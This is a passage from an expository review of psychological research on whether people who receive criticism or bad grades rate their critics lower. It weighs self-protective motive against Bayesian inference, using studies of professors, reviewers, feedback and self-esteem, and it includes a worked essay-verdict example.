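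The other students began with an exercise meant to bolster their sense of worth, which psychologists call *self-affirmation*. Some wrote about a value that mattered to them, and others compared themselves with their peers on traits such as honesty, on which most people think they are better than average. Among these students, the gap between ratings of male and female professors after a bad grade disappeared because they rated the man lower. Their ratings of the woman did not detectably change.

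Hoorens and colleagues inferred that students usually go easy on a man who gives them a bad grade, rather than being especially hard on a woman. Their finding fits poorly with Sinclair and Kunda's account. If students run down a female professor to restore their self-worth, then restoring it in another way should make them kinder to her, and it did not. However, Hoorens and colleagues' inference assumes that the ratings given after self-affirmation were the fair ones, and the experiment had no independent measure of how good the imaginary professor was.

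An attempt to extend the idea to therapists mostly failed. In *Motivated Stereotyping of Women*, a doctoral dissertation, 176 students played clients and received feedback from a male or female therapist, whom they knew from typed materials and a photograph. The feedback was positive, bluntly negative, or negative but kind. The dissertation predicted that students would derogate female therapists more than male ones after negative feedback. Two of its five hypotheses received partial support, and the other three received none.

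With about 29 students in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The dissertation also suggests that people may not hold a woman's gender against her in a profession where women are common. That would fit Sinclair and Kunda's idea, since the stereotype would then be of little use for discrediting the critic, but the explanation was offered after the fact.

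### Blaming the grading system and the form

People who receive bad news can also think less of the method behind it. In the experiment by Hoorens and colleagues, everyone read the same description of how Professor Demuynck awarded grades. Students who imagined a good grade rated the system 6.81 out of 10 on average, and those who imagined a bad one rated it 4.32. The latter group also rated it lower on specific qualities, such as whether the grading was just and careful (4.08 and 4.89 out of 7).

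The writer could similarly reject Daniel's verdict by citing an article on how unreliable literary judges are. She would be blaming the method of judging essays, without necessarily thinking Daniel any worse than other readers.

Criticism can also make people harsher towards things that have nothing to do with it. Hoorens and colleagues asked their students to rate the evaluation form, which had played no part in the imagined grade. Students who had imagined a bad grade liked the form slightly less (4.96 versus 5.11 out of 7). Hoorens and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments in which people showed more prejudice towards one person after someone else had criticised them. A low rating after criticism may therefore reflect some general irritation as well as a judgment of the critic.

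In this experiment, general irritation can explain only a small part of the drop. Ratings of the form differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while ratings of the professor and course differed by more than one.

### How large and how consistent the drop is

The table gives the drops in standard deviations so readers can compare them across rating scales. Psychologists conventionally count a drop of 0.8 as large.

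| Study | What people rated | Drop after criticism or a bad grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gnepp and colleagues | Accuracy of feedback they recalled | 1.08 |
| Gnepp and colleagues | Qualifications of the person who gave it | 0.76 |
| Hoorens and colleagues | Imagined female professor and her course | 1.91 |
| Hoorens and colleagues | Imagined male professor and his course | 0.98 |
| Hoorens and colleagues | Grading system | 1.56 |
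| Hoorens and colleagues | Evaluation form | 0.19 |

The figure of 0.76 is the closest measure of source derogation, because it concerns the critic's qualifications and comes from real events. It may be too high, since the managers could choose which incidents to recall. The figures for professors come from random assignment, but they concern an imagined grade and combine opinions of the professor with opinions of the course. They also include any drop that a fair-minded observer would have shown, because neither study included observers for comparison.

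Sinclair and Kunda asked observers as well as targets, and the difference between the two groups is good evidence that being the target matters. But a discrediting stereotype applied to the critics they studied, so their result does not show how far criticism would lower opinions of critics without one. The male professor in the Belgian experiment is closer to such a critic, and a bad grade still lowered his rating by almost a full standard deviation.

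People rated evaluators lower after being criticised by them in recalled incidents at work, in evaluations of real courses and in an experiment with random assignment. The evidence that critics from stereotyped groups are marked down further is less consistent. In both studies of professors, a bad grade lowered ratings of women more than ratings of men, but the dissertation found little support for a similar effect with therapists, and self-affirmation removed the gap between the male and female professors by lowering the man's rating.

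## Self-protection or reasonable inference

A writer can think less of her critic after an unfavourable verdict without being vain. If she has good reason to believe her essay is sound, Daniel's verdict is some evidence that he reads badly. The managers whom Gnepp and colleagues surveyed thought less of their critics' qualifications, but a fair-minded person in their place might have done much the same.

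The writer may doubt Daniel because she wants to keep thinking well of her work (the *motivated account*), because his verdict conflicts with what she already had reason to believe (the *inferential account*), or for both reasons at once.

### Wanting the critic to be wrong

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the motivated account its standard form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguished the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for reasons that would convince a neutral person, but they search their memory selectively without noticing. After Daniel's verdict, the writer might recall that he once confused two novelists and that he dislikes long sentences. Both memories are accurate, but she does not recall the three times he was right about her work.

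On this view, people can believe what they want only if they can find a justification for it. Kunda describes an experiment in which people read about a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those with reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. But they still recognised that some parts of the study were stronger than others. A writer who wants to dismiss Daniel should likewise find it easier if Daniel has some real weakness as a reader.

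In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez argued that people also demand more evidence before accepting an unwelcome conclusion than a welcome one. In earlier experiments by Ditto and others, which Kunda reviews, students took a laboratory test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students told that they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate, and the deficiency as less serious, than students told that they did not.

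The enzyme experiments do not establish a motive, as Kunda acknowledges. Students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so a test that finds something wrong with them seems mistaken as well as unpleasant. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* raises the same problem about patients who seek a second opinion after bad news but not after good news. Dire diagnoses are usually rare, and a patient may doubt one for that reason. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), psychologists widely accept that people scrutinise arguments more closely when the arguments conflict with their prior beliefs. Close scrutiny of a critic is therefore weak evidence of self-protection.

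### What a fair-minded writer would conclude

How much the writer should lower her opinion of Daniel depends on how sure she was of the essay and of him. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that makes this precise. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. People who hear a report use it to revise their beliefs about both the subject and the source.

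The essay example needs to allow for the mistakes that even good readers make. Suppose the writer is 80% sure her essay is good and 70% sure Daniel is a reliable reader. A reliable reader gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and an unreliable one answers at random.

Across 1,000 such occasions, Daniel would be reliable on 700, with 560 good essays and 140 weak ones. He would wrongly condemn 56 of the good essays and rightly condemn 126 of the weak ones, giving 182 bad verdicts. On the 300 occasions when he is unreliable, he would condemn 150 essays, 120 of them good. Of the 332 bad verdicts, 182 come from a reliable Daniel, so after a bad verdict the writer should be about 55% sure that he is reliable. Since 176 of the 332 condemned essays are good, her confidence that the essay is good should fall to 53%.

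If Daniel praises the essay instead, the same reasoning raises the writer's estimate of his reliability to about 78%. Her estimate differs by 23 percentage points depending on what he said, without any influence from her pride.

The colleague who read the essay thinks it equally likely to be good or weak. Daniel would condemn such an essay half the time whether or not he is reliable, so the colleague learns nothing about Daniel's reliability from the verdict and still thinks there is a 70% chance that he is reliable. The table shows how the result changes with the reader's initial confidence in the essay.

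| Confidence in the essay beforehand | Daniel's reliability after praise | Daniel's reliability after criticism | Confidence in the essay after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 78% | 7% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 78% | 55% | 53% |
| 95% | 80% | 40% | 84% |

A writer who is nearly certain that her essay is good should conclude that Daniel is probably unreliable, and change her mind about the essay only a little. One who suspects that her essay is weak should think better of him for saying so.

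A gap between targets and observers, like the one Sinclair and Kunda found, does not by itself prove a self-protective motive. Their observers may have had less reason than the targets to expect praise.

The economist Michael Thaler writes the motivated account as the same calculation with one more factor. In the form that Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses, adapted to the essay, it reads:

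*odds that Daniel is reliable after the verdict = odds before × strength of the evidence × motive*

Before the verdict, the odds that Daniel is reliable are 7 to 3. A reliable Daniel would condemn this essay 26% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, so a bad verdict multiplies the odds by 0.52. For someone without a motive, the last factor is 1, which gives the 55% in the table. For someone who dislikes the verdict, the factor is less than 1, and if it is two-thirds, the probability that Daniel is reliable falls to 45%.

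A researcher who saw only that final 45% could not tell where it came from, because a writer with no motive who started out 90% sure of her essay would end at 46%.

### Doubting a source with nothing at stake

People rate sources as less reliable after they make surprising claims about subjects that have nothing to do with the person rating them. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people, recruited mostly through a Swedish university, to rate the reliability of various people from short descriptions. The participants then learned what each person had claimed, for example that Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, had recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough, and rated them again. Unexpected claims, such as the valium recommendation, lowered a source's rating by an average of 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while expected claims raised it by 0.45.

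The drop was less clear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people online. Expected claims again raised reliability, by 0.51 points, but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2, an estimate too uncertain to show whether there was a real drop. So people can derogate a source by inference alone, but how much they do seems to vary with the sample and the claims.

Collins and colleagues also found that when a claim came from someone disreputable, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, people believed it less than they had before hearing it, so they were not treating the source as someone who guesses at random. A writer who thought of Daniel in that way would take his criticism as a sign that her essay was good.

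Scientists judge research partly by its conclusion too. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes a 1993 study in which J. J. Koehler sent a report of an invented experiment on extrasensory perception to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The reports had good or poor methods and positive or negative results. About a third of the scientists replied, and both groups rated experiments higher when the results agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics did so slightly more, though the difference was marginally significant.

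A sceptic who thinks telepathy does not exist has good reason to suspect an error in a study that finds it. Parapsychologists and sceptics may also have careers and friendships that depend on being right, so this experiment cannot separate reasonable inference from self-protection.

People who judge evidence by its conclusion can also make an honest mistake that flatters them. In the essay example, Daniel's verdict lowers the writer's confidence in the essay to 53% and in Daniel to 55%. If she then thinks, "And since Daniel is only 55% reliable, I shouldn't take his verdict so seriously", she counts the verdict twice. Starting again from 80% confidence in the essay, but only 55% in Daniel, she would reach 61% instead of 53% and so be too confident in her essay. An observer who had also expected the essay to be good could make the same mistake.

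### Experiments that control what people expected

Researchers can separate the accounts by measuring what people believe about themselves before the source evaluates them. In *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, Sicoly and Ross (1977) told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a task measuring social sensitivity. Each woman said how responsible she was for the result. The researchers' assistant then assigned her either more or less responsibility than she had accepted, and she rated how accurate this judgment was.

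The women rated the assistant as more accurate when the assistant disagreed with them in their favour, by giving them more credit for a success or less blame for a failure. Both kinds of judgment, flattering and unflattering, contradicted what the women had said about themselves, so their stated views gave them no obvious reason to prefer the flattering ones. But they may have given modest answers in front of the researchers. A woman who privately took more credit for her success than she admitted would have found the flattering judgment closer to her real opinion.

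Thaler controlled expectations more exactly. About 1,000 Americans answered questions about politics and their country online, then guessed how many of 100 other people they had outscored, giving the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then received a message saying that the true number was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and the person estimated the chance that it came from True News.

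Suppose that someone guesses 60 and thinks the truth is as likely to lie above 60 as below it. To her, True News is then equally likely to send either message, and so is Fake News. She cannot infer from the message which source sent it, just as the colleague could not infer from Daniel's verdict whether Daniel was reliable. If she trusts the source more when it reports that she did better than she thought, the usual inferential account cannot explain why.

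On average, people trusted good news about their performance more than bad news. But when Thaler divided the results by sex in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020), only men showed this bias, and the effect of good news was about 11 percentage points larger for them than for women. On political questions, both men and women trusted a message more if it suited their party, by about 9 points overall.

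Thaler infers that women are capable of motivated reasoning but were less motivated to believe that they had outscored others on this test. If that is right, people will derogate critics to protect themselves only when the criticism concerns something they want to be good at. This might explain why the women in Sicoly and Ross's experiment, who took a test of social sensitivity, did favour flattering judgments. But the experiments were decades apart and measured different things.

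Modesty could also distort Thaler's results. A man who guesses 55 but privately expects 65 would have good reason to trust a message that he did better than 55. Thaler paid people more for accurate guesses, which discourages modest ones. The results also held among people whose guess lay exactly in the middle of the range they thought likely, which suggests that the results did not come from people misunderstanding what they were supposed to guess.

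Other economists have found less consistent results with messages that do contain some information about performance or other subjects. Thaler cites three papers in which people learned more from good news than from bad, and five in which they did not. Thaler thinks the five missed the effect because people learn too little from any news, which makes a small bias hard to detect. Either way, the effect is probably modest. Thaler's sources also gave no reasons and had no personal manner, so the 11 points do not show how much a person will discount a human critic.

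### Giving people a motive at random

Researchers can also give people a reason to want someone to be incompetent without changing the evidence about that person's ability. Kunda describes an experiment she ran with Klein in which people expected to play a history quiz with a man as either their partner or their opponent. They saw a sample of his answers, all correct. Those who expected to play against him rated his knowledge of history lower than did those who expected to play with him.

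The role gave people no information about how much history he knew, so they had no good reason to rate him differently. The experiment shows that a wish can lower someone's estimate of another person's competence, although the person being judged here was not a critic. Prospective opponents still rated him above average, but they also thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck mattered more, which made his perfect score less impressive.

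Kunda found that women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than light consumers by an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious. If heavy consumers had known more reasons to think caffeine was safe, the men among them should have doubted the article too.

*Of preferences and priors* describes four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, in which some people rated the quality of a politically relevant scientific study without knowing its result and others rated it after learning the result. The first group's ratings served as an impartial standard. In the second group, what people wanted to be true and what they already believed each independently shifted the ratings. This suggests that both motive and inference affect how people judge sources.

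An experimenter could do the same with the essay. Some writers would rate Daniel after reading only his comments on other people's essays, and others after also reading his verdict on their own. If the experimenter had measured beforehand how confident the writers were in their essays, the table would show how much the verdict should have changed their ratings.

### Shared information, self-worth and payment

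Observers make a better comparison if they know what the target knows. Suppose the colleague reads the writer's notes and earlier drafts and also becomes 80% sure that the essay is good. After a bad verdict, the colleague should lower their estimate of Daniel's reliability to 55%. If the writer lowers it to 45%, their shared information does not explain the extra 10 points. The experimenter should still ask the colleague how good the essay is, because the notes may convince the writer more than they convince anyone else.

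In Gnepp and colleagues' role-play, the two sides moved further apart even though both had read the same personnel file. Private knowledge cannot explain this, but role-playing might.

Researchers can also test for a motive by satisfying it in another way before the criticism comes. Kunda cites work by the psychologist Claude Steele on people who act against their own opinions and then change those opinions to avoid feeling foolish. They stop changing their opinions if they have some unrelated way to see themselves as sensible. If the writer doubts Daniel to protect her self-worth, then first writing about her loyalty to her friends should make her judge him less harshly. If she is only inferring how well he reads, it should make no difference, because loyalty is no evidence that the essay is good.

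Self-affirmation did not make the Belgian students rate Professor Demuynck more favourably. This counts against explaining their ratings simply as self-protection, although the grade was imagined and may not have threatened their self-worth enough for self-affirmation to help.

Paying people for accurate judgments discourages them from rating a critic lower out of spite. It does less to correct sincere but biased beliefs, because people who have deceived themselves will expect their biased answers to earn the money. Thaler's participants showed bias even though more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus. But the incentive was weak. Under the scoring rule, someone whose estimate was off by 10 percentage points lost at most about a cent on average, so larger payments might have reduced the bias.

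In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others often reasoned more carefully. In some of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Kunda suspected that people who also want a particular answer may use the extra effort to build better excuses. A writer who must defend her opinion of Daniel to a prize committee could reread the essay with a more open mind or prepare a longer list of his faults.

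### Reasoning fairly from an inflated self-view

Together, the experiments show that people sometimes doubt a source because they dislike its message and sometimes because they did not expect it. None of them shows how much each reason contributes to the lower ratings people give an ordinary critic.

Even a writer who weighs a verdict perfectly will be unfair to her critics if she starts out too sure of her work. Suppose instead that her confidence is accurate and 80% of her essays are good. In the example, Daniel would condemn about a third of her essays. Her opinion of him would fall after each unfavourable verdict and rise after each favourable one, but across all the essays it would average 70%, the same as at the start.

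Now suppose that she is still 80% sure that each essay is good, but only half of them are. Daniel would condemn half, and her opinion of him would average 66%. She responds correctly to his verdicts, but she was too confident in the essays before he judged them.

Many people have inflated opinions of their work. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. But overconfidence is not universal. The men in Thaler's experiment expected to outscore 55.3% of other people but outscored 49.5%, while the women expected to outscore 44.5% and outscored 45.4%.

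In that experiment, more overconfident participants also favoured good news more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that motive and inference are hard to separate over a lifetime. A writer who has explained away bad verdicts for 20 years may be 80% confident in her work when she receives Daniel's verdict, and given that confidence, she can doubt him without any error in reasoning. An experimenter who measures her confidence only on that day will treat it as a reasonable expectation, even though it results from her earlier self-flattery.

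An overconfident writer marks her critics lower than they deserve whether or not she does it to protect herself, so her reason may not matter to anyone who uses those marks.

The reason does matter for how a critic should respond. If the writer is protecting herself, Daniel might keep her trust by first acknowledging what she does well, or by giving his verdict in private. If she is drawing an inference, he would do better to point to the sentence where her argument fails, or to show that his past verdicts were right. Such evidence should also help with a self-protective writer, because on Kunda's account people give up a welcome belief when they cannot find a justification for it. He could also tell her how often writers as confident as she is are wrong. If it were half the time and she accepted that this applied to her, she would start out 50% confident that she was right, and her opinion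 of him would stay at 70% after his criticism.

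## When critics keep or gain credibility

Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, found that readers rated negative book reviewers as more intelligent than positive ones, but less likeable. According to a magazine column quoted in The Dish (2014), Amabile took excerpts from two reviews that one critic had written for *The New York Times*, removed the critic's name and edited each into a favourable and an unfavourable version. The 55 students who read them thought the unfavourable reviewer was more competent, but also colder and crueller.

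Amabile used the result to explain why people who feel insecure about their intelligence tend to be critical, because finding fault makes them look clever. Readers might also see a trade-off between warmth and competence. Kervyn and colleagues (2016) describe a *compensation effect*, in which judging someone favourably on one leads people to judge them unfavourably on the other.

If the same holds for essays, a stranger who overhears Daniel's verdict may think him sharper than Ruth, and like him less.

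### Bad reviews that readers expect

Most online reviewers do not gain credibility by being negative. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, had 347 students judge someone who had given a blender either one star or five. The students rated the one-star reviewer about 0.7 standard deviations less credible. The researchers also found drops for other products, from about 0.2 standard deviations for wine to 0.8 for a hiking trail, although one study that used reviews of a scale found no significant difference.

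These readers had not made the blender, so they had no pride to protect. Kim and Goodman argue that people expect reviews to be good, since 68% of Yelp reviews give four or five stars. A bad review conflicts with that expectation, and it is easier for readers to doubt a reviewer they don't know than to revise what they expect.

To test this, the researchers chose some things that people expect others to complain about, including public parking and the office that issues driving licences. For batteries and chocolates, students gave the negative reviewer an average credibility of 3.94 and the positive one 4.61. For parking and the licence office, the averages were almost the same, at 4.21 and 4.24. The gap also disappeared for a vacuum cleaner when the researchers lowered readers' expectations of praise.

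The inferential account predicts this, since on that account a bad verdict counts against a critic only if people expected a good one.

Expectations may also explain why Amabile's findings differed, since readers of a newspaper's book pages are used to professional critics finding fault. But the two sets of studies also used different measures. Amabile's students rated intelligence, whereas Kim and Goodman's measure combined expertise with trustworthiness, and a reader can think a reviewer both brilliant and unfair.

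In a large sample of Amazon reviews, Wu's *In Search of Negativity Bias* (2013) found that negative reviews were no more helpful to readers than positive ones of similar quality. If critics write more careful reviews than admirers do, they may get credit for the care rather than for the criticism.

### Warnings

People seem to give a source credit for bad news when it warns of danger. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed people pairs of product descriptions that differed in one important sentence and asked which author was more competent. One description of a trek through the Amazon warned that leeches could cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 73% chose the author who gave the warning and 22% chose the other.

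The researchers then replaced the birds with something negative but harmless, the poverty of the region. Participants still favoured the author who mentioned the leeches, by 71% to 25%. In a third experiment, they favoured the warning about a washing machine by 67% to 33%. The warning had no such advantage for a seaside resort and a brand of nappies, where an earlier group had seen little difference in danger between the two versions.

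So people were rewarding the mention of danger, and a negative tone alone did not produce the effect. The samples may not be typical, because the researchers excluded between a fifth and a third of participants in each experiment for finishing too quickly to have read the texts properly.

A critic of an essay can also warn the writer about an avoidable loss, for example by saying "The judges disqualify anything over 3,000 words, and yours is 3,400" rather than "your essay is dull." Such a warning might well raise her opinion of the critic, but Boyer and Parren did not test warnings about people's own work.

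### Why onlookers cannot stand in for targets

Amabile's students, Kim and Goodman's shoppers and Boyer and Parren's readers were all observers. A harsh review may save an observer the price of a bad book, but it hurts the author's sales and reputation. It also contradicts the opinion of the book that she formed over years of work.

Having something at stake can affect liking and respect differently. *Evaluation as a function of correspondence and hedonic relevance* reports an experiment in which people read anecdotes about someone whose behaviour either fitted their role or departed from it. Participants saw the behaviour as good, bad or neutral. How much they liked the person depended only on what they thought of the behaviour, but how much they respected the person also depended on whether the behaviour seemed to come from the person rather than the role. An examiner whose job is to find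 faults may therefore lose less respect than a friend who points them out unasked, though none of the anecdotes involved someone criticising the reader.

Targets and observers reacted differently in Sinclair and Kunda's experiment. Amabile's result therefore does not show that writers admire people who review their books harshly, and Kim and Goodman's does not show how much further the person criticised lowers their opinion of the critic.

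### What targets think of themselves

The target's opinion of herself makes some difference to how she judges the source. Stake (1982), in *Reactions to Positive and Negative Feedback*, gave 236 students three tests and asked them to estimate, as a percentile, their potential for college and career work. The students then received results randomly set 12 to 15 points above or below their estimates, so the good and bad news contradicted those estimates by about the same amount.

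They still rated the test as more accurate after good results (5.06 out of 7) than after bad ones (3.90). The difference depended on self-esteem, which Stake measured with a scale about ability and performance.

| Self-esteem | Accuracy of the test after good results | Accuracy of the test after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.65 | 4.06 |
| Medium | 5.17 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.40 | 4.04 |

Among students with low self-esteem, the difference was not statistically significant. Good results put students in a better mood than bad results did, and this effect did not detectably depend on self-esteem, although students with high self-esteem were in a somewhat better mood overall.

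*Consistency over flattery*, by Ayduk and colleagues, cites a later meta-analysis that found much the same division. People's feelings about feedback mostly reflect a wish to think well of themselves, while their judgments of its accuracy depend heavily on whether it agrees with what they already think. A writer with a low opinion of her work can be miserable after Daniel's verdict and still believe he is right.

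Stake also found that students gave bad results almost as much weight as good ones, even though they called the unflattering test less accurate. They raised their estimates of their own potential by 8.3 points on average after good results and lowered them by 7.4 after bad results, moving about halfway towards the result in both cases.

Because the source was a test, students could not suspect it of spite. A human critic might lose more credibility, or less if people feel uncomfortable calling someone incompetent.

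People with low self-esteem also differ in how far they trust their own judgment. Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs (2003), in *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes*, had 144 students with very high or very low self-esteem solve scrambled words. For some, the words became easier so that they could notice themselves speeding up. An experimenter then either praised their performance near the end or made a neutral remark. The students rated how much they had improved, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 9.

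When the experimenter's remark was neutral, students with high self-esteem took their own progress as a sign of improvement, scoring 7.04 if the words had become easier and 5.14 if they had not. Students with low self-esteem scored 5.40 and 5.27, so their progress made almost no difference. But praise from the experimenter raised the scores of both groups.

The researchers then tested the effect of bad news on 81 students with low self-esteem. These students believed it whether it came from their own slowing pace or from the experimenter's comment that they had had trouble near the end. The average score was 5.81 with neither kind of bad news, 3.45 when the words became harder, 4.32 after the critical comment, and 1.81 after both.

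Josephs and colleagues suggest that people with low self-esteem may not see themselves as a credible source of good news. If so, a writer who distrusts her own favourable opinion of her essay has little reason to doubt Daniel or his verdict. But the researchers did not give bad news to anyone with high self-esteem, and they measured whether students accepted the feedback, not what the students thought of the experimenter.

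People with low self-esteem do not believe every outside source. *Psychological Motives and Defensive Person Perception* (Assor, 1987) reviews experiments in which they accepted very favourable evaluations unless they expected to perform a task and be evaluated again soon. Someone who must soon live up to praise has a practical reason to be cautious about it.

### Expertise, power and group

Qualifications may not protect critics from losing credibility. Kim and Goodman varied whether the reviewer of a hiking trail had credentials, and they report that negative reviewers seemed less credible than positive ones either way. An expert critic can still start with more trust and so end up more credible than an amateur who gives praise.

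Depending on someone seems to discourage people from disparaging them. Assor reviews experiments on *dominance-motivated* people, who want to be in charge. In the first, they rated competent, high-status people less favourably than people of lower status and competence. In the later experiments, participants expected to work with the person they were judging, and most did not devalue someone who threatened them, although in one experiment they disliked that person. Assor attributes this to the need for an accurate picture of someone you must deal with. An employee may resent her manager's criticism but hesitate to conclude that the manager is a fool, because misjudging the manager could hurt her chances of promotion.

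These experiments studied reactions to threatening partners rather than to critics, and the comparison is between separate experiments that may have differed in other ways. However, among the dominance-motivated people, those who devalued a dominant future partner showed a larger fall in physical arousal, measured through the skin, which suggests that devaluing the partner was self-protective.

People resist criticism of their group more when it comes from an outsider than from a member. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two co-authors described this *intergroup sensitivity effect* in 2002. According to *Being One Of Us* (Rascle, Charrier and colleagues, 2019), it happens even when the outsider argues well. Some of this caution is sensible, because an outsider may be hostile or ill-informed, but people who reject a well-argued point because of who made it are ignoring evidence they could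 check for themselves.

Rascle and colleagues tested whether a source's group and expertise affect how useful feedback is after a failure. They had French pupils, about 12 years old on average, throw sticky balls at a target, and analysed the 122 who thought they had done badly. A teacher, either their own or another, told each pupil that the causes of their result were things they could change, such as effort or strategy, and claimed either high or low expertise in the task. The pupils improved only when their own teacher claimed high expertise.

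The pupils knew their own teacher and had never met the one from another school, so familiarity may explain the difference as well as group membership does. In a second experiment with 120 undergraduates, everyone improved, but those who received feedback from an expert in their own group improved most. The feedback was encouraging, and the researchers measured performance rather than the source's credibility. The results suggest that expertise may do little to help a critic whom the target regards as an outsider.

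### A reputation for harshness

A critic who condemns everything gives a writer little information about her essay, so a harsh reputation should make criticism count for less and praise for more. Spencer (2014) tested this in *The Effect of Evaluator Reputation on Feedback Acceptance* with 113 students who had written stories about people in photographs. Before the evaluation, an assistant quietly told each student either that the evaluator was really harsh and everyone so far had done badly, or that the evaluator was really easy and everyone so far had done well. The evaluator then gave the student a randomly assigned score of 9.7 or 4.3 out of 10 for "social awareness".

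After criticism, students rated their own social awareness at 6.8 on average if the evaluator was supposedly harsh and 6.4 if she was supposedly easy. As expected, the harsh evaluator's criticism did less damage. But her praise also seemed to have less effect, since the average rating after praise was 8.1 with the harsh evaluator and 8.5 with the easy one.

Spencer suggests that students may have trusted the easy evaluator more because they liked her better, or may have suspected that a harsh evaluator's praise was insincere. The pattern may also be due to chance, since the combined effect was borderline (p = .05) and neither difference was statistically significant by itself. Spencer did not ask students how credible they found the evaluator, so they could have discounted a harsh evaluator's verdict without thinking she was a worse judge.

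A reputation for harshness may therefore protect a critic's standing while making the criticism less useful. If the writer knows that Daniel dislikes nearly everything, she learns nothing new about him from his criticism of her essay, and little about the essay.

### High standards and an assurance

A critic can also explain why the criticism is harsh. In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) had Black and White undergraduates write an essay and gave them detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer. Some students received only the criticism, some also received general praise, and others received the criticism with an explanation that it reflected high standards and that the student could meet them.

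Black students who received only the criticism rated the reviewer as more biased than White students did, and were less motivated to continue with the task. When the reviewer also mentioned high standards and gave the assurance, Black students responded as favourably as White students. General praise worked less well. Mentioning high standards without the assurance also worked less well in a second experiment.

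Glessmer (2023), in *Currently reading Cohen, Steele & Ross (1999)*, explains that Black students may suspect that stereotypes have biased a White mentor's criticism. Adding a message that the reviewer has high standards and believes the student can meet them can help resolve this attributional ambiguity. High standards are another plausible cause of harsh comments, so by Kelley's principle they make prejudice a less likely one. High standards alone leave open the possibility that the reviewer thinks the student incapable, but the assurance counts against it.

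Comfort alone is unlikely to explain why the message worked. Hearing that they were capable may also have soothed the students, but general praise is pleasant too, and it helped less. The researchers assigned the messages, unlike the future-focused conversations in Gnepp and colleagues' role-plays, so other differences between critics cannot explain the messages' effect.

Casad and Bryant appear to describe this paper when they write that African American students revised less because they believed White students received milder comments. The experiments varied what the reviewer added to the criticism, so that description does not fit them. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about how students react to a double standard.

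David Yeager and colleagues tried the approach in schools in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014). Teachers wrote critical comments on seventh-grade pupils' essays, and the researchers attached a note to each. Some notes said the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them, while others said only that the comments were feedback. About 70% of Black pupils who got the first note revised their essays, compared with 17% who got the second. The increase among White pupils was smaller.

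That trial involved only 44 pupils, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Revising an essay does not prove that a pupil thought the teacher fair, though a pupil who had dismissed the comments as prejudice would have had little reason to revise.

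## Reviewers, teachers and doctors rated by the people they judge

Conferences ask researchers to rate the reviews of their papers, universities ask students to rate the lecturers who grade them, and clinics ask patients to rate doctors who may have just refused them a prescription. In each case, people rate someone who judges them, and the ratings sometimes affect that person's pay or promotion.

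People often confuse three claims about such ratings: that those judged rate judges lower for unfavourable judgements, that they do so even when the judging was equally good, and that judges respond by becoming more lenient. The third doesn't follow from the first two, since many students could rate lecturers lower out of resentment without any lecturer changing a grade.

### Authors rating their peer reviewers

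The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, asked volunteers at the 2022 conference to rate the quality of reviews on a seven-point scale. The volunteers included 3,429 authors, who rated reviews of their own papers. They had read the reviews but did not yet know whether the conference would accept their papers. Researchers who had reviewed the same paper or overseen its reviewers, along with outside experts, also rated many of these reviews.

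Authors rated reviews more highly the more favourable they were. The other three groups showed no strong trend like this. But reviewers who recommend rejection might still write worse reviews, so the researchers looked for pairs of similar reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection, that the same author had rated. The longer review in each pair was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average ratings for the two reviews were within one point of each other.

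Goldberg and colleagues report that, in the remaining 418 pairs, authors rated the rejecting reviews 3.24 on average and the accepting reviews 4.65. If ties are split evenly, the accepting review got the higher rating 82% of the time.

Authors also rated the rejecting reviews lower on five-point scales, by 1.12 points for understanding the paper and 1.28 points for supporting their claims. They were therefore criticising how well the reviewer had understood the paper and argued, not just reporting that the review had upset them. However, they rated the review and not the person, and an author can think that a capable reviewer wrote a poor review.

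The matching is imperfect. The other raters' scores could differ by up to one point within a pair, which is large beside a gap of 1.41, and those scores are a rough guide to quality. When two people compared the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time. But even if the accepting review had been a full point better in every pair, about 0.4 points of the authors' gap would remain unexplained. The NeurIPS data are therefore good evidence that authors rate unfavourable reviews lower than their quality explains, as far as other researchers can judge that quality.

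They do not show that the authors were protecting their pride. Authors tend to expect their papers to be accepted. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021 and found that the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%, while the conference accepted about 25% of papers.

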